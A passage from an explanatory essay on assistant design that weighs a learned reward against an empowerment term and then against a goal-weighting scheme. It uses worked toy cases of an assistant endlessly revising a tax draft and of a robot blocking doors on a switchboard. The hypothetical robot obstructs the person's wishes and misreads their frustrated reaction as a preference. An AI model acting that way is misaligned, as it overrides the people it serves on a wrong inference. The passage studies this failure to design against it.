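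The same weight must also be low enough to let people finish things. If submitting a tax return has a reward of 1.0 and leaves 0 bits, and endlessly revising the draft has a reward of 0.5 and leaves 3 bits, the assistant submits the return only if c is below 0.17. Any weight between 0.05 and 0.17 therefore handles both cases. But if the reward model overrates throwing papers away even more, at 1.4, c must be above 0.3 in the desk case, and no single weight works for both. The empowerment term can correct small errors in the learned reward, but intense optimisation tends to find large ones.

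### Learning which goals to empower

Another hybrid, like the compromise that Heitzig and Potham suggest, keeps a list of possible goals and changes their weights as the person acts. In a simple version, the robot maximises

Σ b(g) × C(s, g)

where C(s, g) is the person's capability to attain goal g from state s, and b(g) is the robot's current probability that the person has that goal. Equal probabilities give something close to an empowerment measure. As evidence accumulates, the robot behaves more like one that infers a goal and helps with it.

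On the switchboard, suppose the list contains eleven goals, four for entering a room and seven for flipping a particular switch. With equal weights, the robot blocks the doors, because working switches serve seven goals and working doors only four. Now suppose someone who wants a room tries a door 90% of the time, and someone who wants a switch tries one 10% of the time. After the person tries a door once, the odds in favour of a room are 4 × 0.9 to 7 × 0.1, a probability of 84%, so the robot unblocks the doors. Extra computing without that observation would not have corrected the error.

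The correction depends on the robot's model of the person's behaviour. If the robot is slow to unblock the doors, the person may give up and flip two switches out of boredom. The same model then reduces the probability that the person wants a room to 6%, and the robot keeps the doors blocked because it has mistaken a reaction to its own interference for a preference. To avoid this, the model has to account for what the person could do at the time, because a person facing four blocked doors can only flip switches or wait.

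Designers could also prevent any goal's weight from reaching zero, for example by always spreading 10% of the total equally over the list. The rooms would then keep a combined weight of about 9%, enough for the robot to leave the doors working when it loses nothing by doing so, but not enough for it to give up the switches. A larger share would protect the person better against wrong guesses but would also give more weight to goals that nobody has. If the list covers only the user's goals, the robot still has no more reason than before to leave a bystander's door open.
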